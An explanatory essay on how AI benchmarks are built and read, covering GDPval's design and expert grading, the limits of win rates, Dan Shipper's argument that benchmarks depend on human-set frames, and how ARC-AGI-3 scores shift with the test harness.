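Suppose, as an extreme example, that someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set scores close to 50%. The person reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, which raises its score above 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among the 100 sets. The combined answers score about 60%, or about 69% if the person starts with 400 sets. They would score 50% on new questions, because they contain no knowledge of the subject.

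Developers rarely behave like this, and the classic check on a heavily used benchmark was reassuring. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, as Sanmi Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* (2026). The new images were harder, so the fall does not prove overfitting. If repeated use had badly distorted the results, the models fitted most closely to the old test should have dropped in the ranking, and they mostly did not.

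Koyejo, who also worked on the study of Chatbot Arena, concludes that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. However, Koyejo warns that the ImageNet result covers only a new, harder sample of the same task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a benchmark may rank models in the wrong order when they have been trained towards the test to different degrees.

Newer evidence on language models fits this distinction. Leading models largely kept either their scores or their order on new arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K, on Humanity's Last Exam after its answers were corrected, and on Anthropic's rewritten chart questions. None of these fully repeats the ImageNet study, since they involve fewer leading models or reuse old questions. But they suggest that new questions of the same kind change the best models' results much less than a new format, or equal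 practice for every model, changed the results in the study of 56 older models.

### False, narrow and general gains

A higher score can reflect no improvement, an improvement at one kind of task, or an improvement that carries over to others. A single test cannot tell these apart, but a series of them can:

| Kind of gain | New questions of the same kind | Same knowledge or skill in a new format | Different tasks |
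|---|---|---|---|
| False | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Real but narrow | Remains | Shrinks or disappears | Disappears |
| Real and general | Remains | Remains | Partly remains |

The 17-point gap between identical models on Chatbot Arena was a false gain. The newer models' 7-point lead on MMLU was real but narrow. They would probably have kept it on new multiple-choice questions, but they lost it when they had to answer without lettered options. Claude Mythos Preview's lead on the 2026 mathematics olympiad was also real, but only tests in other areas could show how general it was.

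A narrow gain can still be valuable. The mathematics practice that raised older models' scores on GSM8K taught them to solve word problems, which is useful in itself, unlike the ability to choose between four lettered answers. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI is "pretty sure" that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond can answer other science questions of that kind. If developers build practice environments for enough kinds of paid work, many narrow gains could make a model useful across much of the economy, even without the general ability that people tend to infer from a high score.

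## GDPval: how a test of office work was built and largely passed

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models directly on the work professionals do at a computer. A model gets a request and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan, rather than answer short questions. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the name comes from gross domestic product because OpenAI drew the tasks from the industries that contribute most to it. At launch, the best model's work matched or beat a human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Seven months later, the top score was 84.9%.

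### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* from 1,320 tasks in 44 US occupations. To choose the occupations, they started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of GDP, including manufacturing, finance, health care and government. Within each sector, they picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, generally five. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

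GDPval used O*NET, a US Labor Department database of the tasks in each job, to decide which occupations were mainly digital. GPT-4o labelled every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, after weighting tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. Lawyers, accountants and software developers qualified, as did registered nurses and police supervisors, though for the last two GDPval covers only the work done at a computer.

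GDPval chose its occupations by wages, so it is a broad sample of office work rather than a collection of unusually hard problems. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) considers this a mistake in a test of the best models, because it expects AI's early revenue to come from a few specialized fields.

OpenAI then hired people with an average of 14 years of experience in their occupations, accepting fewer than 10% of applicants. The hires wrote tasks based on their own work, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished deliverable. The median task in the public set would take an expert five hours, and the longest would take 100. At least three people reviewed every task, and one of them had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the materials provided.

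An AI model also screened the drafts for missing files and for tasks that looked too simple, but a task could be included even if models could already complete it. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, GDPval therefore didn't launch with scores artificially lowered by adversarial filtering.

### One task and how experts grade it

A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, also titled *GDPval*, includes a task in which the model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The model has to write a PDF, readable on screen and in print, with a procedure the other concierges can follow to enter these reservations. It gets one file with the steps for making a reservation and another with screenshots.

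The task is mostly to turn these two files into a clear and attractive guide. Someone has already decided that the team needs a guide, written down the steps and taken the screenshots. Shipper's argument about frames concerns this kind of preparation.

OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the headline scores come from this public set. Experts in each occupation read the request and files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

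The grading was only partly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The launch ranking also compares each company's model together with its tools, because Claude ran in its ordinary user interface, which had a new feature for creating files, while OpenAI's models had web search and could run code.

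Appearance strongly affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on layout and formatting. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, but it scored about nine points lower, mainly because of formatting errors such as the stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs.

Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. GPT-5 did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%, the black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The gain was real, since a client would also object to black squares in a report, but it shows that a GDPval score can rise quickly for fairly superficial reasons, without any change in the model's knowledge of law or accounting.

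### From 48% to 85%

GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, won or tied only 13.7% of its comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Newer models did much better:

| Reported | Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
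| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

GPT-5.2 was the first of these models to win or tie well over half the time (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI called it the first model whose work equals or beats that of human experts when the task is clearly defined. The April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which gives no details of the grading, so comparing them with the 2025 results assumes that OpenAI kept the same method.

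Leaked answers probably don't explain most of this rise, because experts compare whole documents and a model can't gain much by remembering one number or letter. Training on similar work is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI has since said that it trained GPT-6 Astra specifically for professional environments, and it may have done something similar with earlier models. Gains from such training would be real but might not extend to other kinds of work.

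By April 2026, GDPval had become poor at ranking the best models. The top five models in OpenAI's table, four of which were its own, scored between 80.3% and 84.9%. With 220 tasks, a difference between two models is reliable, as a rule of thumb, if it is at least about 4.7 points. Averaging nine comparisons per task would lower that threshold somewhat. GPT-5.5's 4.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 may therefore be real, but its 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be noise.

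GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3% on GDPval, below the ordinary version. It beat the ordinary version on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, so the reversal on GDPval may also be noise. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is about 0.90 for the top five scores, on the border between high and very high. It falls to about 0.20 when the formula uses the true number of tasks. Close scores alone don't make a test saturated, and GDPval's ceiling is hard to determine because people do the grading.

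### What it means to beat the experts

The win-or-tie rate gives the model full credit for every tie, so a score above 50% does not necessarily mean better than human, though it is often described that way. If two equally good professionals tie in 10% of their comparisons, each wins 45% and has a win-or-tie rate of 55%. In general, if a share t of comparisons are ties, equal quality gives a score of 50% + t/2. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, so it was a little further from parity than the 2.4-point gap to 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, which is well past parity under any plausible share of ties.

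The graders also disagree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the expert's work and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable, they defined agreement as:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one grader records a win and the other a tie, that counts as half an agreement. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if two people each picked a winner by coin toss.

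It would be easy to mistake 71% for the highest score a model can get. A simple model shows how the two numbers are related. Suppose there are no ties, one deliverable in each pair is really better, and each grader independently recognizes it with probability g. Two graders agree when they are both right or both wrong:

agreement = g² + (1 − g)²

For an agreement of 71%, g is about 82%. A model would then score only about 82% if its work were better on every task, and about 18% if its work were worse on every task. More graders would make these figures more precise but would not move them closer to 100% or 0%.

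But GPT-5.5's score is above this range and GPT-4o's is below it, so g can't be the same for every model. Graders are probably more reliable when one deliverable is much better than the other, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models. Ties also add a little to strong models' scores. A clearly better model could therefore score well above 82%, although some graders would still prefer the expert's version as a matter of taste. Comparing one expert's work with another's would help show how much of the remaining gap is due to taste, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not report such a test.

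Other experts re-rated a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. The most common verdict was that the model's work was usable but weaker. Experts judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The 23% can't be used to correct GPT-5's score, because nobody rechecked its wins, and some of those would presumably have been reversed too.

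These ratings also show that a win rate doesn't measure how serious a loss is. A slightly plainer slide deck and a wrong diagnosis each count as one loss. A model can therefore raise its score by improving its formatting while still making the same dangerous mistakes, which matters for the paper's estimates of the time and money AI could save.

Beating the human baseline on GDPval means that professionals who compare a model's deliverable with one made by an experienced colleague usually prefer the model's or have no preference. That is a considerable achievement, since the colleague's version took hours of skilled work, but it doesn't show that the model's version is always good enough to use.

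### Does a win rate have an upper limit?

Patwardhan and colleagues list "no upper limit" among GDPval's advantages. They argue that other metrics can saturate quickly, while a win rate remains usable because OpenAI can replace the human deliverables with work from increasingly strong models.

As long as human deliverables remain the baseline, win rates cannot exceed 100%, and the gaps between models' win rates shrink near that limit. Suppose one model beats the experts 85% of the time, ignoring ties. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which Chatbot Arena also uses, it is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as strong as the experts. A new model twice as strong would beat the experts 92% of the time, a gain of only seven points. If the older model became the baseline, the new one would beat it 67% of the time, 17 points above an even match, which leaves more room to measure further gains.

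Comparing a model with another model also measures something different from comparing it with a person. A score against human work gives an employer some idea of whether a model could do a task as well as an experienced employee, while a 67% win rate against last year's model shows only that the new one is better. Converting that win rate into a comparison with people requires assuming that graders' preferences form a single consistent ranking, which they may not. Graders could prefer model B to model A for its layout, and still prefer the expert to both for accuracy.

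A new baseline also can't remove a limit that comes from the task itself. A guide to golf club reservations, for example, can only get so good. Once two versions are both accurate, complete and easy to follow, graders have to call a tie or choose on taste, and the win rate provides little information about the models. Longer and more difficult tasks leave more room for differences in quality. At launch, models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

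Artificial Analysis runs a separate test, GDPval-AA, that already compares models with one another. According to its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the test uses the same 220 public tasks and gives every model access to the web and a command line through one harness, Stirrup. AI judges blindly compare pairs of deliverables, and the results become Elo ratings, a scale from chess with no fixed maximum. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890 and GPT-5.5 at 1,769. On the usual Elo scale, that 121-point gap means Claude would win about two-thirds of their comparisons, but it can't be converted into a percentage of wins against human experts.

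Using AI judges avoids the cost and delay of paying experts, the main drawback of OpenAI's method according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. But the judges may be biased. OpenAI built an experimental grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement among the experts. It was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't process them. Artificial Analysis has its own judging system, so these figures don't directly apply to it. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis was using version 2.1 of its test, and the June ratings may not be comparable with newer ones.

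OpenAI has since moved to different tasks. The table of professional benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) did not include GDPval. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported results on GDPval v2, an internal successor that covers long workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the same gains. These gains don't show how much room for improvement is left on the new test, since a six-point gain could take a model from 30% to 36% or from 90% to 96%. They also can't extend the original GDPval series, which ended at 84.9%, because the tasks are different.

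### What the tasks leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of GDPval covers only work that people can do alone on a computer and hand over as a file. They left out physical work and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. Each task consists of one request and one response, with no chance to clarify the request, get feedback on a draft or adjust to a change of plan.

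GDPval covers a smaller share of the work when the work is divided more finely. The public set includes 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET (63%) and 25 of the 35 skills (71%), but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that O*NET lists for the relevant occupations (14%). Task coverage is low partly because the public set has only five requests for an average occupation, while O*NET lists about 33 tasks, though one request often involves several of them. The full set is six times as large and probably covers more. Still, a claim based on the public set that a model has mastered an occupation would rest on five samples of that occupation's computer work.

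Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that the requests supply the full context, while in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what the task is. The graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified, meaning that they were about as clear and detailed as people would expect at work. This suggests the wording is realistic, but in a real job such a request may follow a long conversation that the test leaves out.

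To test how much context mattered, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote shorter versions of the prompts, on average 42% of the original length. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work as worse with these prompts than with the full ones, largely because the model struggled to figure out the missing context.

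The direction of this result is more useful than its size. The experiment tested only one model and used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates don't match the main results. Patwardhan and colleagues also don't report giving the shorter prompts to human professionals. Professionals would probably have done worse with them too, and without their scores we can't tell whether missing context hurts models more than it hurts experts. GPT-5 may also have lost some comparisons because the shorter prompts left out formatting expectations, which a real employee could have asked about.

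Newer models may cope better. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. GDPval's original format can't measure how well a model asks questions, because nobody is there to answer them.

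## What is decided before the model begins: the argument about frames

Each GDPval request contains decisions that someone made before the model started work. Dan Shipper runs Every, a company that writes about AI and builds software with it. In Every's *After Automation* (2026), he argues that all benchmarks depend on such decisions, so a high score is no evidence that a model could have made them itself.

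### The argument in five steps

1. To measure a model's work, someone has to freeze a problem into a fixed form.
2. A person chooses that form, including the wording, the materials and the standard of success.
3. Models get better at problems of that form until the test saturates.
4. A person can then choose a new form on which the same models score close to zero, and the cycle starts again.
5. A high score therefore shows that a model can work inside a frame that someone gave it, but not that it could have set the frame.

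The first two steps are close to true by definition. The histories of MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval support the third, at least in outline. The fourth is the easiest to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if nobody ever managed to write a harder test, a good result on a test that supplies the problem wouldn't show whether the model would have found the problem unaided.

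Shipper needs the fourth step to support the larger claim that people will always have work to do outside the frame, and that automation even raises the demand for experts. Every's *After ‘After Automation’* (2026), a follow-up published six days later, summarizes the reasoning. Models improve quickly on benchmarks because a benchmark is an existing way of posing a problem, which developers can train on. People can step back and pose a different problem.

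Shipper's company, Every, reviews AI models and builds products on them, as Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief* explains, so it benefits if readers believe that AI tools make experts more valuable. He could still be right, but evidence from elsewhere should count for more than his company's experience.

### Every's own benchmark

Shipper's main example is the Senior Engineer benchmark, which came from a failed project. He had made a document editor called Proof by vibe coding, which means describing what you want and letting AI write the code. The program kept crashing and duplicating documents, and he needed a senior engineer to fix it. The benchmark gives a coding agent the code from before the repair and a long complaint, written in the voice of a frustrated amateur, that asks for a plan to restructure the program from first principles. Two rewrites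 by human engineers, who also used AI, serve as references for grading. Most agents identify roughly what the rewrite should look like but patch the old code instead.

In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100 on its best run, about 30 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Human senior engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s, according to Shipper, who guessed that models would reach that range within a year. Every's *Vibe Check* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 91 on its release in June, 19 days after that guess.

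Shipper argues that the score of 62 reflects both GPT-5.5 and the prompt. The prompt reads like a simple complaint, but it suggests a rewrite from first principles, identifies the live collaboration code as the likely source of trouble, and mentions invariants, the rules that must hold throughout a program. Without those hints, he says, the score would drop. If the prompt asked only for a fix to the recurring errors, the score would be close to zero, because the model would fix them one by one without attempting a rewrite. The score would rise if the prompt named the files to cut down or told the model to check that the app works before stopping.

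Shipper words these as predictions rather than measured results. The near-zero case is also a weaker example than it looks, because a model that fixes errors when asked to has followed its instructions. A good engineer might object and recommend a rewrite, and Shipper thinks the test leaves out that ability. Measuring the difference would require testing both prompts on engineers as well as models.

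The benchmark is thin evidence for other reasons too. It comes from one company and consists of one task on one codebase, which doesn't show how the models would do on other programs. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark*, the results page, uses a human reference of 96 points, above the range in the essay, so whether Claude Fable 5 has caught up with the engineers depends on which figure one uses. Claude Fable 5 also ran at maximum effort, while the other models ran at a lower setting. For at least one model, the score is the average of marks from two AI graders, one built on Anthropic's Opus and the other on OpenAI's Codex.

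According to the same page, GPT-5.5 carried out a plan written by Claude Opus 4.7. Planning the new structure is a large part of the task, so the score that Shipper presents as GPT-5.5's breakthrough reflects the work of both models. This division of work also complicates his argument, because one model supplied part of the frame in which the other worked.

### What the GDPval audit task leaves open

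Shipper finds the same hidden human work in GDPval. In his example, the model plays an auditor checking a bank's figures on financial crime. It gets a spreadsheet of risk metrics for two quarters and must calculate a sample size and each metric's change, select a sample, and save everything in a new workbook. The request sets the confidence level at 90% and the tolerable error rate at 10%. The sample must include changes of more than 20%, five business units with past problems, two metrics with higher risk weightings, rows with zeros in both quarters, and entries from particular countries and lines of business. The request also specifies which column to mark and what to name the tabs.

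Somebody with an auditor's knowledge had to decide all of this. Shipper calls that contribution "smuggled intelligence" and asks how the model would have done if he or his readers had written the prompt. GPT-5 did worse in an experiment with shortened GDPval prompts, which also suggests that the model's performance depends partly on what the prompt writer contributes.

But the request leaves some professional judgement to the model. If the auditor expects to find no errors and wants 90% confidence that the true error rate is below 10%, the sample needs 22 items, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. If the auditor wants to estimate the error rate to within 10 points at the same confidence, the sample needs about 68 items, using the usual formula of 1.645² × 0.25 / 0.1². The model has to choose the calculation that suits the purpose. The request also requires emphasis on exceptionally large changes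 but gives no threshold, so the model has to set one.

In many offices, a senior colleague would do the framing by writing a list like this and handing it to a junior one. A model that completes the task well has done only the junior's share of the work, but employers also pay for the senior's.

Epoch AI shares Shipper's distrust of the headline number. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* calls using complex benchmarks to predict when AI can do people's jobs "fundamentally flawed" and gives GDPval as its example, though it considers GDPval's tasks realistic and carefully made. Shipper quotes GDPval's launch results loosely. He writes that Claude Opus 4.1 was better than the experts 49% of the time, but the figure in the GDPval paper is 47.6% and includes ties.

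### How far a harness can move a score

ARC-AGI-3 provides much better evidence that the frame affects the score. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of 135 game-like puzzles in March 2026. An agent sees a grid and can act on it, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan its moves.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule at launch. On each level it is:

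level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The score counts only moves that change the game, so an agent can think for any length of time without penalty. An agent that needs ten times as many moves as the human reference gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. The four leading models that ARC Prize tested at launch all scored below 0.4%.

The human reference is the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard. People have solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. A model that scores 50% could therefore be described as far behind humans, who have solved every game, or as slightly ahead of the average tester.

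In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
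|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Press reports mostly compared 99.9% with 62.7%. Those two runs differed in reasoning effort as well as in how much of its own thinking the model could keep, although Business Standard said only the second had changed. At the same "high" effort setting, the gap is 45 points. The table also shows that extra reasoning seems to help a great deal with the standard harness, apart from the odd result at low effort, but makes almost no difference with the adapter, because the model is near the maximum even without it.

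OpenAI had explained the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with the newer model showed an even larger gap.

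This strongly supports Shipper's second step, since the test-setter's choice changed the score by more than a third of the scale. It gives weaker support to the idea of smuggled intelligence, because the adapter contains no hints about any of the games. It lets the model remember what it has already worked out, as a human player would, and OpenAI's own products do the same. The low score came from a restriction in the test, so a frame can hide a model's ability as well as add to it.

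ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to cope with it. François Chollet, its co-founder, accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, because they can add human intelligence to the model's score. In tests with Duke University before the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness that did this. It scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

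TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, still a huge improvement for two months. Developers can also rerun a test under different conditions until the number improves, a practice that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call "benchmaxxing."

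Later models show that the harness can change the order as well as the level. The standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize. The best scores come from the same reports and from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Standard harness | Best score in any setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
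| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the standard harness but comes third when each model uses its best setup. In their best setups, the four models score within 2.5 points of one another and close to the maximum, so the test is saturated. With the standard harness, their scores are spread over 31 points and the leader still has room to improve. Saturation therefore depends on both the test and its harness, since the 135 games are the same in both cases.

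Some evidence also suggests that progress inside a frame carries over only partly to similar problems. In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the official record from 7.8% to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though results on Witness can't establish what Anthropic trained on.

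### What a new failure would have to show

Shipper calls it "trivial" to bring scores back to zero by changing the frame. It is indeed easy to find something that models do badly. For example, they did badly when Epoch AI asked them to identify the step of an IKEA manual in which each part first appears. But few people do this for a living, so employers can learn very little from that failure.

A model's failure also doesn't show that people have an advantage unless people do better on the same test. A model that scores zero on the unsolved questions in FrontierMath: Open Problems matches the human experts, who haven't solved them either.

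Shipper's proposed successor to his own benchmark looks more relevant. It would test whether a model can decide when a rewrite is needed, choose its scope, keep the right invariants, manage the move to the new code and judge the result. Companies pay senior engineers to do these things. But how far models lag behind engineers at this work has to be measured, and test-makers' predictions about where people will keep an advantage have a mixed record. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that models might solve the games but would need many more moves than people. By September, GPT-6 Astra, run with the provider adapter, was using fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels.

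Even a real human advantage may cover only a small part of the work. Suppose a rewrite takes 100 hours, 20 to decide what to do and 80 to do it. If a model takes over the 80, people are left with 20. If the next model takes over three-quarters of those, 5 remain, and if the one after that does the same, 1.25 remain. At each stage, someone could write a fair test of the remaining human work on which the models of the time score close to zero. Yet by the last stage, companies would have to order 80 times as many rewrites to keep the engineers as busy as before. Shipper expects cheap rewrites to become far more common, but that is a forecast about demand, which benchmark scores can't confirm.

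Shipper's own comparison with Zeno's paradox illustrates the difficulty. In the paradox, Achilles never catches a tortoise with a head start, because each time he reaches the place where it was, it has moved a little further on. Shipper casts people as the tortoise, 50 yards ahead. But a real Achilles does catch up. If he runs ten times as fast as the tortoise, the gaps he has to close are 50 yards, 5 yards, 0.5 yards and so on, and these infinitely many gaps add up to 50 / (1 − 0.1), or about 55.6 yards.

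In the same way, models could catch up on a definite date even if there were always another frame, provided that each frame lasted a fixed fraction as long as the one before. If the first lasted a year and each later one lasted half as long as the one before, together they would last two years. Nobody knows whether frames are getting shorter in this way. GPQA lasted about two years by one estimate, and ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months with the more generous harness, but two tests of such different things don't make a trend. Harder frames could also last longer. Shipper drops the comparison at the end of his essay because the model isn't racing anyone. It stops when it finishes a task and waits for the next prompt.

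### Can models learn to choose the problem?

Shipper accepts that models will get better at deciding whether a program needs a rewrite, and his own company, Every, has published some evidence for this. Its review of Claude Fable 5 describes a report the model produced from a single prompt. The report combined hundreds of survey responses from subscribers with the company's web analytics, identified the biggest obstacle to turning readers into customers, and proposed an experiment that nobody on the team had suggested. This is one anecdote from an enthusiastic review, and a person had presumably asked the model about customers. But finding out which problem matters most is a large part of what Shipper means by framing.

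ARC-AGI-3 tests a narrower version of the same ability. ARC Prize says it rewards "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear", and the best models now do this very well. But each game's goal is set before the model begins, so the model has to discover the goal and never has to decide whether it is worth pursuing. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI.

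That difference may explain why the first model with a perfect score got a cool reception. Every's 30-person team tried GPT-6.2 Astra on its ordinary work, and no one loved it. Mowshowitz reports that the team found it stopped too soon when asked to build a complete program. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Several mathematicians and engineers among his correspondents were much happier with it, and they tended to bring it already well-defined problems.

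A similar dispute arose in mathematics after OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that Astra had solved a group of open problems. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the company hadn't disclosed which problems the model had tried and failed to solve. He suspected that the idea for the search came from a person, but he also wondered whether OpenAI's real advance was using AI to find open problems that suited this kind of search. In that case, the model would have done some of the choosing. Marcus also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's distinction between solving open problems and building theory, and sees no evidence yet that Astra can build theory.

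AI has since helped settle even more famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Claude. ARC Prize's organizers described the achievement in terms Shipper could accept. Faisal reports that they said AI had shown it can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. Bernhard Riemann had formalized this one in 1859. The organizers' next test, ARC-AGI-4, is meant to measure whether models can come up with new ideas.

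### Who sets the goal

Shipper thinks his argument will still hold when models can choose problems well. He imagines an AGI that runs continuously, learns as it goes and moves freely from one frame to another. Such a system would still pursue a goal that somebody gave it, whether a concrete one like getting more sales from a web page or an abstract one like finding new scientific ideas. He writes that "the frame is not the framer", meaning that someone outside the system would still decide what counts as progress.

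Shipper distinguishes autonomy, which current agents have, from agency, which he thinks they mostly lack. An agent can work for hours without help, but only in service of someone else's goals. A toddler can't write code or summarize a spreadsheet, but it invents games all day and wants things for itself. Shipper argues that AI companies are building their models to be helpful and compliant, which works against this kind of agency, so he thinks the gap will remain however capable the models become.

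In *Automation's Asymptote*, the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives called the essay one of the best treatments of the subject it had found and recommended it to readers uneasy about automation. But this part of the argument gives them less comfort than it seems to. Earlier in the essay, framing meant skilled work, such as choosing an auditor's sampling criteria or the scope of a rewrite. Here it means only having a goal, which can take one sentence to state. The owner of a company with no employees could tell an AGI to make a profit and leave everything else to it. The owner would still be the framer, but there would be no work left for an auditor or an engineer.

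Shipper would probably reply that a goal like "make a profit" is never enough, because situations change and someone with expertise has to keep deciding what matters now. That may well be true of today's models. Whether it stays true depends on how much of that deciding models learn to do, which we have to find out from evidence, not from the distinction between a frame and a framer.

His point about agency also depends on a choice developers make. If companies keep models obedient because customers want them that way, the gap lasts only as long as companies keep making that choice. A company could build a system that sets its own aims, though that might be unwise.

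### Whatever has not been done yet

People tend to raise the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it, as happened with chess. Researchers call this the AI effect. Douglas Hofstadter popularized the remark, which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Scientific American gives the Turing test as another example. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to say which is which. It became the main yardstick for machine intelligence, but when GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025, the result barely made the news.

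The term AGI arose partly from the same habit. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, and it caught on because it described something broader than the games and narrow tasks machines were succeeding at. A lot of money now depends on it. Under an October 2025 agreement, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, which affects Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anyone who applies that definition has to choose a frame by deciding which work to count and how to compare the results.

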